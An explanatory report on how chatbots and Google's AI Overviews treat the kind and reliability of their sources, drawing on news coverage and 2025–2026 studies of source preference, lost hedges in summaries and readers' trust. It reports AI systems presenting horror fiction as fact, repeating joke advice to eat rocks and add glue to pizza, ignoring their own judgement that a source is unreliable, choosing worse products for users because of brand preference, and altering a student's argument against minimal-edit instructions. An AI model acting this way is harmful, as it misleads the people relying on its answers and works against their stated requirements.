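AI Overviews are the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results. In June 2026 the technology site Futurism found at least 20 that described fictional entities as real. The entities came from the SCP Foundation, a website of horror stories written as agency files. Dupré's *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* describes a search for SCP-565, a dead man's head that crawls across the seabed like a crab. The Overview gave the man's name, mentioned DNA and dental records, and recommended the "official" document. SCP-426 is a toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster, and its Overview began, "Hello, I am SCP-426".

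Although the SCP site has a prominent disclaimer, hardly any of the Overviews called its entries fictional. A few mentioned "lore" or a "universe". Digital Trends later repeated the searches and found that some Overviews now labelled the entities as fiction, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026).

The model may have been unable to tell fiction from fact, or it may have been talking the way fans do. Dupré points out that most people who search for SCP codes are probably fans who know the stories are invented. Fans don't add "in the story" to every sentence when they discuss them, and a model that has learned from their discussions may not either. Greeting the user as a toaster looks more like joining in a joke than like a mistake about toasters. If so, the model left out a phrase that fans would supply for themselves,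 but that a child who had seen a frightening clip could not.

That explanation doesn't work for the best-known errors of 2024, when AI Overviews were new. One overview recommended eating "the right rocks" for their minerals, apparently based on the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Another suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that these were "generally very uncommon queries" and didn't represent most people's experience. The rarity of the queries is probably part of the reason for the errors, since serious writers seldom discuss how many rocks to eat and a joke can be the closest match.

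Roytburg also describes a later Overview that repeated the glue advice and cited a *Business Insider* article about the original mistake. The Overview did not mention that the article had reported the advice as a blunder.

Some fictional pages have no disclaimer. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a feedback loop between Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website led Elliott to think he had missed something major in an investigation for ProPublica. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrician's office. A model can't discover this from the website alone and has to check other sources, as fact-checkers do.

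Chatbots have done better against deliberate propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but NPR was more cautious about the summaries above search results, which varied in performance.

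### Misquoted scripture

With scripture, a model can identify the genre correctly and still get the text wrong, as when it writes "The Quran says" before an invented verse. In IslamicEval, a 2025 competition, 13 teams worked on detecting such errors in answers about the Quran and the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did). *IslamicMMLU* (2026) describes IslamicEval as the first competition of its kind and notes that the competition's dataset contains errors from several models.

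A later competition, *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), includes a task about answers that are right on the main point but wrong in a verse number, a quotation or an attribution. A system must decide whether an Arabic answer contains an error and then choose the correct answer from six similar options. These errors are hard to notice because a reader who knows the main point is right has little reason to look up the verse.

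For hadith, a wrong attribution can matter as much as wrong wording. Muslim scholars traditionally judge a report partly by the people who passed it on, so a chatbot that credits a doubtful report to a respected collection gives it authority it doesn't have. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) argues that misquoted verses and misattributed hadith can cause spiritual or even physical harm.

The most quoted figure for how often models misquote the Bible comes from Bobby Gruenewald, the head of the Bible app YouVersion. According to Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026), he said that the best models do so at least 15% of the time and some as much as 60% of the time. His company has decided not to let AI answer spiritual questions, so he has an interest in the result. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as a misquotation. Israel365 News mentions both changed punctuation and invented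 verses, which are hardly comparable.

Retrieval should help a chatbot quote scripture accurately, because the chatbot can copy the verse it fetches. Ansari AI, a chatbot for Islamic questions, works this way. But copying doesn't determine which translation to use or whose interpretation to give, and believers differ on both.

### Recognising, acting and telling

A chatbot can present a joke as fact for different reasons. The model may not recognise that the page is a joke. It may recognise the joke but use the claim anyway. Or it may take the kind of page into account but not mention it in the answer.

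Researchers can test whether a model recognises a kind of source by showing it a page and asking what it is. They can test whether the model uses that information by changing only the source of a claim and seeing whether the answer changes. They can read the answer to see whether it states the kind of source. Most of the research so far is about the first two questions.

### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, measures whether models use what they know about sources. It uses invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters so that no model could have read about them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote about each one in several styles: *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction, and a rambling conspiracy document with no known author. Each document had a matching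 web address.

For example, an encyclopedia-style article about an invented disability institute gives its annual budget as $11 billion. In a fan-fiction story about the same institute, a worried mother remembers reading that it has $9.5 billion. The test uses documents like these in three tasks.

- **Ignoring a bad source.** The model gets a question that only an untrustworthy document answers, among 15 irrelevant pages. It should say that it doesn't know.
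- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
- **Filtering a summary.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out a detail that appears only in the unreliable one.

In all three, the instructions tell the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. In the last two columns, the reliable source was *Britannica*.

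| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Gave the wrong figure in a contradiction | Put the fan-fiction detail in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, nearly always chose *Britannica* over the fan fiction when the two disagreed, so it could tell them apart. When the fan fiction was the only source, o3 gave the story's figure almost every time. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all the models could say which sources were better when asked directly, but didn't consistently act on their own ranking.

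This can happen within a single answer. While Gemini was planning a summary, its reasoning included a note that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source" and should be used with caution. Its draft then included a vague reference to grants for local projects, which appeared only in the story. The final summary named the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

Bigger models in the same family did no better overall. Models that reason before answering were better at resolving contradictions, but their lead was smaller in the summaries. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the problem starts in training, which mixes text from every kind of source without labels.

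The test is harsh in some respects. In the first task, any answer except "I don't know" counts as a failure, so "a fan-fiction story gives the budget as $9.5 billion" would fail just as "the budget is $9.5 billion" would. Many users would find the attributed answer more helpful than no answer. The researchers also class Reddit as only potentially trustworthy, so it isn't obvious that a summary should leave out everything from it. When o3 was given a Reddit post and a *New York Times* article, it used the Reddit detail 86.7% of the time.

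The documents are also imitations, and models sometimes suspected that the facts were invented. To check this, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles on the same subjects from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o gave the wrong detail or failed to choose in 28.8% of these cases, compared with an average of 20.3% with the imitations. Unreliable news reads much more like Reuters than fan fiction does, which may have made the task harder.

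### Have later models closed the gap?

The models in the SMeL Test date from mid-2025 or earlier. Later studies use different tests, so they can't show directly how much models have improved, but they find the same gap in some newer models.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied whether it gave its estimate as a bare claim, with a plausible method and valid statistics, with the same method and impossible statistics, or with technical jargon from the wrong field.

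In one version, the dissenting source surveyed 2,400 customers and reported a margin of error with a total width of 0.06 percentage points. The correct width for a sample that size would be three or four points. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw the claim alone, with instructions to review its statistics, it identified the flaw every time. In the thread, its reasoning included doubts about the figure only 15.4% of the time, and it still endorsed the source in about two-thirds of those cases.

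Pradhan and Goley scored each model's final estimate from 0 (matching the other sources) to 1 (matching the dissenter). Opus averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Jargon from the wrong field didn't sway the models, so sounding technical wasn't enough. But they treated a text that read like a competent analyst's report as if it were one, even when its numbers were impossible.

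The researchers then gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their figures are a little more encouraging. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 with impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 with valid ones. In practice, though, nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing the errors.

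In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) distinguished between judging sources poorly and failing to act on a sound judgement. They asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the models that a named news outlet had given a particular figure, usually a false one, and asked again. A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more when the outlet is reliable.

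The size of the change in the models' answers correlated at only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and at 0.07 with its popularity. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with scores that combine several expert assessments. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models were therefore mediocre at judging outlets and made only partial use of their judgements. Rating the outlet first raised the correlation between the changes and actual reliability only to about 0.09.

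Larger and newer models were better at rejecting false figures but no better at taking an outlet's reliability into account. The lack of improvement is partly a result of how the study measured it. A model that is highly confident in the right answer should reject a false figure from any outlet, and the outlet's reliability then has no effect on its answer. GPT-5 kept its correct answers 92% of the time, so a low correlation between outlet reliability and its answers is less worrying than it would be for a model that often adopts false figures.

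Some models defer more to a source when told outright that it is more reliable. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers attributed a wrong answer to a source and told the model how often the source was right. As the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, Google's open model Gemma went from deferring to the wrong answer 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, and Claude went from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed.

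*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0% of the time. They should have moved away from that answer, because a source that is always wrong rules out the answer it gives.

### Which sources models favour

Several studies from 2026 keep the content fixed and change only its stated source. Researchers say a model prefers a source if it chooses that source's version more often, all else being equal.

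Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The tables had no writing style to influence the choice. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of naming the sources as

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

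where P(A) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer. If a model gives A 50% without sources, and 62% once A comes from a government office and B from a private person, its preference for the government office is 0.12. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

Most models preferred information from government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This order makes sense for a date of birth, but less so for what it is like to live with an illness. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference, even though repetition from the same source adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

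When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, models stated a stronger preference than their choices showed, but in the same direction, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In another 38, their stated preference was the opposite of the one their choices showed. Asking a model which source is more credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which one it will favor.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, put different outlets' names on news stories with the same meaning and asked 12 models which story had higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and products. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, often in ways that made sense in context. The *New England Journal of Medicine* was chosen in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but 19% when they were about computer vision.

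The models also failed to connect some sources with their other names. One model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its handle on the social network X. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly had no effect.

In real searches, such preferences can leave users worse off. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models working as *agents*, meaning that the models ran searches and chose products, hotels and research papers for a user. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and showed each item in every position in the list.

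Every model favoured some sites over others. When an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured site, and the agent chose just one of them, it chose the worse item 68% of the time in the typical case. When the worse item came from the disfavoured site instead, the agent chose it 2% of the time. Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference, and putting a favoured site's name on the same item made agents choose it more often.

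These agents responded more to particular brands than to kinds of source. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, which is the same kind of shop. Ten favoured the hotel site Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Some of this may be reasonable, because a site's reputation can indicate things a short listing leaves out, such as how the site handles refunds. The preference shrank when Song and colleagues filled in missing information about the items, which fits this explanation. But a user who asked for a hotel with a pool and free parking would presumably rather get both than book through a familiar website.

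### When the kind of source counts too much

Models can also rely on genre more than they should. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models to judge whether genuine news articles from a single collection were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news (such as politics and crime). The gap was 8.8 points for GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap.

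Lai then had the entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news, with the same main claims. This made little consistent difference, so the style of celebrity reporting can't be the main reason for the errors. In a sample of the errors, models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as inferior to other journalism. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment-news fact-checker roughly halved its false alarms, but the same instruction did little for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek also sorted the articles into the two genres, which is a weakness of the study, although human coders checked a tenth of them.

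Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that models judge spiritual and scientific claims by separate standards. Guan took vague New Age statements from an earlier study in 24 countries and attributed them either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. People had rated the statements 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when they came from the physicist. The six models mostly rated them more credible when they came from the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, most models found the physicist more credible. Guan used only two statements of each type, so other wordings might give different results.

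In another of Guan's experiments, two villagers forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then gave the better forecaster's word more weight on natural explanations, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but five of the six gave it almost no extra weight on whether spirits had caused it. That seems a reasonable limit on how far to trust someone for forecasting a river well. The result also shows that these models can distinguish quite sharply between kinds of claim, so repeating fiction as fact isn't a sign that they can't.

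### What chatbots cite

A chatbot's answers also depend on which pages its search finds. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected the pages the chatbots cited. A detection program called Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

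Modest detector errors wouldn't change the estimate much. If Pangram caught 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones, for example, the true share would be about 13%. If it caught 80% and wrongly flagged 1%, the true share would be about 19%. Interpreting the figure is harder, because knowing that a page is AI-written doesn't establish its genre or reliability. A health agency may use AI to draft a page that its doctors then check, and many people write unreliable pages without AI.

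Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining. A system built on Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's own archive and once from the open web. Five experts reviewed the answers and judged their sources before the service relaunched.

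The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed, or 35%, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles much less often, and only for being out of date. The share of individual web sources that were bad could be much lower than 35%. If each citation had an 8% chance of a flag, an answer with five citations would have about a 34% chance of containing at least one. A reader can't identify the bad citation from how the answer reads, because fluent, relevant answers were no less likely to cite a flagged source.

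The system already had instructions to prefer reputable sources. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted sites raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The web-search answers never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. The model may not be the only cause, since it can't cite a page its search doesn't return. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention evidence that reputable news sites block AI companies' software more often than sites that carry misinformation do. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* also attributes chatbots' choice of sources partly to engineering and legal considerations.

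Good sourcing and correct answers don't always go together. Stanford HAI tested six chatbots in February 2026 and found that many were over 90% accurate on multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a stricter test of four chatbots, which the company Forum AI reported in May. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers therefore failed only on bias or choice of sources.

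### Judgements that readers don't see

A model can judge its sources correctly without the reader learning anything about them. On the SMeL Test's real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know" 22% of the time. One question was about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, which was yellow in one article and pink in the other. When asked to explain, Gemini wrote that the articles disagreed and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. A reader who saw only "I don't know" wouldn't learn that Reuters had reported a colour.

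When the archive didn't cover a question, the Icelandic system usually declined to answer and explained why, so readers knew to look elsewhere. Web search nearly always returned an answer, but readers had to find out for themselves whether it came from a government office or an opinion column.

Most of these studies score the model's choice or its final number, not the information it gives readers about the source. A good first step toward measuring that would be to count how many of the SMeL summaries that used the fan-fiction detail also attributed it to a story.

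## How a single conversational voice changes readers' judgement

Even a chatbot that chooses good sources usually rewrites them, and the rewriting can remove details that readers would have used to judge a claim. Suppose that someone asks how to stop cramp at night, and one of the pages the chatbot finds is this forum post, made up for illustration:

> ok I fit kitchens for a living so don't take medical advice from me lol, but I was getting cramp in my calf every night and a mate told me to put a bar of soap in the bed. My wife thinks I've lost it. I think it's working?? Haven't had one since Tuesday. Then again I've also started drinking more water at work so maybe it's that.

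The chatbot might turn it into this:

> Placing a bar of soap in the bed may help prevent nocturnal leg cramps. Drinking more water during the day can also reduce their frequency.

Both sentences of the summary are cautious, one with "may" and the other with "can", but the poster's own doubts were more informative. He wrote that he had no medical training, that his evidence was a few nights without cramp, and that the water might have been what helped. In the summary, the water is a second remedy instead of a reason to doubt the first. The joke about his wife was also useful, because readers could tell from it that other people find the idea odd.

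### Hedges

Linguists call expressions such as "maybe" and "I think" *hedges*, because they weaken a claim. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, counted hedges in the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos and in a small language model's summaries of them. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "I feel that", fell from roughly 5% of the words in the transcripts to about 1% in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became slightly more common, and words expressing certainty became rarer. The summaries were still cautious, but they used impersonal phrases such as "may help to prevent" in place of the speaker's hesitation.

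Wake and colleagues then asked another model to classify the videos. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of them misleading and 10 sound. The model accepted 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound when it read full transcripts and 32 when it read summaries. With summaries, it also accepted more of the sound videos, 8 out of 10 instead of 4. The gap between its acceptance rates for sound and misleading videos therefore shrank only from about 38 percentage points to 30. The summaries mostly made the model more trusting, though people might react differently.

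*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with one another by putting 11,000 real search questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and collecting Google's AI Overviews for the same questions. The last row of the table is an estimate of the number of tentative words per answer, calculated by multiplying the average answer length by the share of tentative words.

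| | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 87 words | 140 words | 83 words |
| Tentative words ("perhaps") | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words ("always") | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Tentative words per answer | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Certainty words fell by 30% and 50%, only a little less than tentative words, which fell by 40% and 60%, so Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that search reduces hedging while "preserving" confident language. With search, GPT-4o-mini also used about as many tentative words per answer as before, but its answers were longer. The Overviews did use fewer tentative words per answer.

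These figures don't show how many hedges a rewrite removes, because Huang and colleagues didn't count the hedges in the source pages. Some of the drop may also be justified. A model that has just looked up a date has less reason to write "perhaps", unless the date it found is itself a guess.

Hedges can also disappear because a model draws less on the pages that contain them. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into individual statements and estimated how strongly each cited page supported them. Pages with certainty words, or with words like "because", contributed more than average. In Google's Overviews, forums and social media scored 22.1 percentage points below average, so the kitchen fitter's post might contribute little even to an answer that cited it. This may be partly because forum posts tend to be short, and short pages also contributed less.

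The soap summary also turns one man's experience into a general claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) looked for this in 4,300 language model summaries. The odds of stating a general conclusion rather than a restricted one were about twice as high for the summaries as for the original abstracts. For example, a summary might say "the drug helps patients" where the abstract says "the drug helped the patients in this trial".

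*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models use more negations and adverbial clauses than human authors, which suggests that their sentences are more qualified. But it also reports that models often remove references when someone asks them to improve a text, so a scientific claim can keep its qualifications and still lose its provenance.

### First person and humour

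Writers often show where a claim comes from by using "I". Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when asked for a general revision, and by 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

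One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model told to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps". It also wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

Jokes are harder to count than pronouns, so the evidence about humour consists mostly of examples. In another essay, a student wrote that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*, and Google's Gemini changed this to "what once seemed like futuristic fiction". Losing that joke does little harm, but on a forum the tone may be the only sign that a writer isn't serious, as with the Reddit post about putting glue on pizza.

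A model's effect on emotional language depends on the task. Abdulhai and colleagues found more emotional words after models edited essays, whereas Wake and colleagues found fewer after a model summarised videos. Improving an argument may involve adding persuasive words, while condensing an hour of talk requires removing words.

### One voice or several?

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit texts and 1,000 scientific ones. The meaning stayed close to the original, but the texts became more alike. Where the change was statistically significant, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. In further tests, software that predicted authors' age, politics or personality from their writing did worse on the rewritten versions, though still better than chance.

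Their examples include a story whose narrator is strapped to a chair and can only twist from side to side. In the academic rewrite, this becomes "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". Few readers would mistake the rewrite for a research paper, because it still describes a narrator strapped to a chair. A rewrite can change the register completely without hiding the genre if the events reveal it, but a post about leg cramp has no such events.

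Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, had seven open models write new texts in five registers: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. A program counted 67 grammatical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and *nominalisations*, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("reduction" from "reduce"). The researchers then measured the distance between 600 human texts and 600 model texts in each register as

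distance = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts.

The distance between two sets of texts is close to zero when they have the same mix of features. Two sets of human texts were rarely more than 0.0025 apart, and every model was farther than that from the human texts in every register. The gap between models and people was much larger for conversation than for how-to articles. All the models used longer words than people did, and nearly all used more nominalisations. The phrase "reduce their frequency" in the soap summary also uses a nominalisation.

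Models can write in more than one style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of model-written English and Czech, says there is "no single 'AI language'", because the differences from human writing depend on the model and the genre. It draws on *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), which compared 16 models and found that they generally imitated genres better before the training that teaches them to follow instructions. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT wrote differently for a Wikipedia entry and a college essay, but varied its style less than people do. Chatbot answers therefore sound alike partly because models have a narrower range of styles than people, and partly because users nearly always ask them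 for the same kind of text, an answer to a question.

### The same words in different settings

Researchers can separate the effects of presentation and wording by showing people the same texts in different formats. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people four texts on uncontroversial topics, such as the Academy Awards and the US Senate. Each person saw them as images of a ChatGPT answer, a Wikipedia page or plain text.

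The ratings hardly differed between the three groups. On a five-point scale, median trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three, and median competence ranged from 4.25 to 4.33. ChatGPT had written half of the texts, and participants found those clearer and more engaging than the Wikipedia texts, but no more trustworthy. None of the texts had major errors, so the experiment couldn't measure how well participants told true statements from false ones.

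Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 556 and 666 participants, for *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Participants read a static encyclopedia page, watched a video of a chatbot typing out the answer, or listened to a voice assistant. Half of the texts contained deliberate errors. For example, one advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it won't notice them.

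People were generally best at telling accurate from inaccurate texts when the texts appeared on the encyclopedia page. They did worse with the voice assistant in both experiments. The evidence is weaker for the typing chatbot, where the difference from the page was statistically significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.029, compared with p = 0.212 in the first). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the format had no effect. The two chatbot results are compatible, because an experiment of this size can easily miss a small effect.

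Half of the participants in the second experiment saw versions without brand names. Removing the names made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on what people think of ChatGPT or Wikipedia. Participants rated encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, yet found the same passages more credible when a conversational agent presented them.

Anderl and colleagues suspect that *social presence*, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being, is part of the reason. On a seven-point scale, social presence averaged 3.72 and 3.53 for the typing chatbot in the two experiments, compared with 2.49 and 2.56 for the encyclopedia. People who felt more social presence also gave higher credibility ratings. But the researchers didn't vary it separately, so they can't tell whether it caused those ratings. Their analysis also looked at overall credibility, so it doesn't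 explain why readers missed errors.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) provide the clearest numbers in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They gave 405 people four health texts in Polish, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The two true texts said that warm foot baths can help with a fever and that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. The two false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

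| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format did not significantly affect ratings of the true texts, but it considerably affected ratings of the false ones. Readers' discernment with the chatbot was a little over half what it was with the article. The average rating of the false texts still stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every format, so most readers had some doubts about them. Frequent chatbot users rated the false texts in the chatbot format much the same as people who rarely used chatbots.

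### Why the results differ

Huschens and colleagues' finding of no difference fits the later results better than it first seems to, because they used only accurate texts, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also found no difference for accurate texts. Anderl and colleagues suggest that how noticeable the conversation is also matters, and a still image of ChatGPT makes it less noticeable than a video of it typing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used still images too.

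The type of falsehood probably also matters. Anderl and colleagues hid two to four errors in otherwise accurate passages, so participants had to read closely to find them. The main claims of the Polish texts were false, and readers could reject urine therapy at a glance. An article promoting it, with a photograph and sharing buttons, may have reminded them of clickbait. If so, the article format made readers more suspicious, rather than the chatbot format making them more gullible. A plain-text version would have helped test this, but only Huschens and colleagues included one, and they used no false texts.

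With only two false texts, the result could also be specific to urine therapy or blood pressure. The participants were mostly students and people recruited through social media, and 80% were women. Anderl and colleagues recruited from an online panel in the UK and used six topics, then four.

Nobody in these experiments chose a question, talked to a chatbot or asked it to explain its answers. Anderl and colleagues also excluded the roughly 7% of participants who looked up the facts. That exclusion was reasonable in a test of presentation. But fact-checkers learn most about a page by leaving it, so the experiments may understate the value of showing readers a page whose publisher they can look up.

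Experiments that keep the wording the same also don't measure the effect of rewriting. Someone who asks a chatbot about cramp gets both the chat format and a rewritten text, without details such as "since Tuesday". An experiment could test both changes together by showing some people original posts and articles, and others a chatbot's version of them. The combined effect might be larger than the experiments with identical wording suggest, or smaller if the chatbot left out the worst claims.

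### Why the forum did worse than the chatbot

Participants rated the false texts higher on the forum than in the chatbot conversation (p = 0.032), even though a forum post comes with a user name, votes and a recognisable layout. If the loss of these genre cues were the main problem, readers should have judged the forum posts better than the chatbot's answers. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero excluded the 49 people who misidentified the format, so everyone in the results knew what kind of page they had seen.

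The most likely cause is the user name, which suggested expertise in health. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero think participants may have taken the posters for doctors. The voting buttons may have added to the effect by suggesting that other members had approved the advice. Anyone can choose an impressive user name, and votes measure popularity, so readers had little reason to rely on either.

The forum posts were also unusual because the researchers had matched the texts across formats, so participants saw a forum's layout without its usual language. In a real thread, someone recommending urine therapy might have joked about it or admitted to having no training, and other members might have told him to see a doctor. The experiment therefore shows that some forum cues can mislead, but it doesn't show that real forums are worse than chatbots.

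Whether a chatbot harms readers by removing cues depends on which cues it removes. The Polish participants might have judged better without the expert-sounding username, but someone deciding whether to put soap in the bed would want to know that the advice came from a kitchen fitter.

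## Techniques for tracing an answer to its sources

Before a chatbot can tell a reader that its advice about cramp came from a kitchen fitter, some part of the system has to connect the advice with his post. *Attribution* means establishing which source supports or produced a statement, whether or not the reader sees it. The source that supports a statement may not be the one that produced it. For example, a model may have learned from many web pages during training that people put soap in their beds, write the sentence from memory, and then cite the kitchen fitter's post because it agrees, even though the post played no part in producing the sentence.

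*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds the sources that caused a model to write it. The table shows what each main technique is used to find.

| Technique | What it looks for | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | Support | A search and a long prompt for each question | Cites a page that doesn't support the claim, or that the model didn't use |
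| Searching afterwards | Support | A search for each statement | Finds no support, or a page that merely agrees |
| Removing passages | Cause, among retrieved pages | Dozens of extra runs per answer | Struggles with duplicate pages and with memory |
| Matching the wording | Shared phrases in training text | An index of all the training text | Loses paraphrases |
| Influence functions | Cause, in training text | Very heavy computation | Returns loosely related documents |
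| Training with source names | Support, from memory | Extra training | Names the wrong document |
| Credentials and watermarks | How a file or text was made | Cooperation from toolmakers | Disappears in copying or paraphrase |
| Genre classifiers | The kind of page | Labelled examples | Mislabels rare genres |

### Citing while writing, or afterwards

Usually, the model cites its sources as it writes. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) described a version that became a standard for researchers. The system searches a collection of 100-word passages, numbers the best few, and puts them in the prompt with the question, two sample answers and an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer, putting up to three passage numbers after each sentence. It predicts these numbers the same way it predicts the words around them, so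 a number may not point to the passage the model used.

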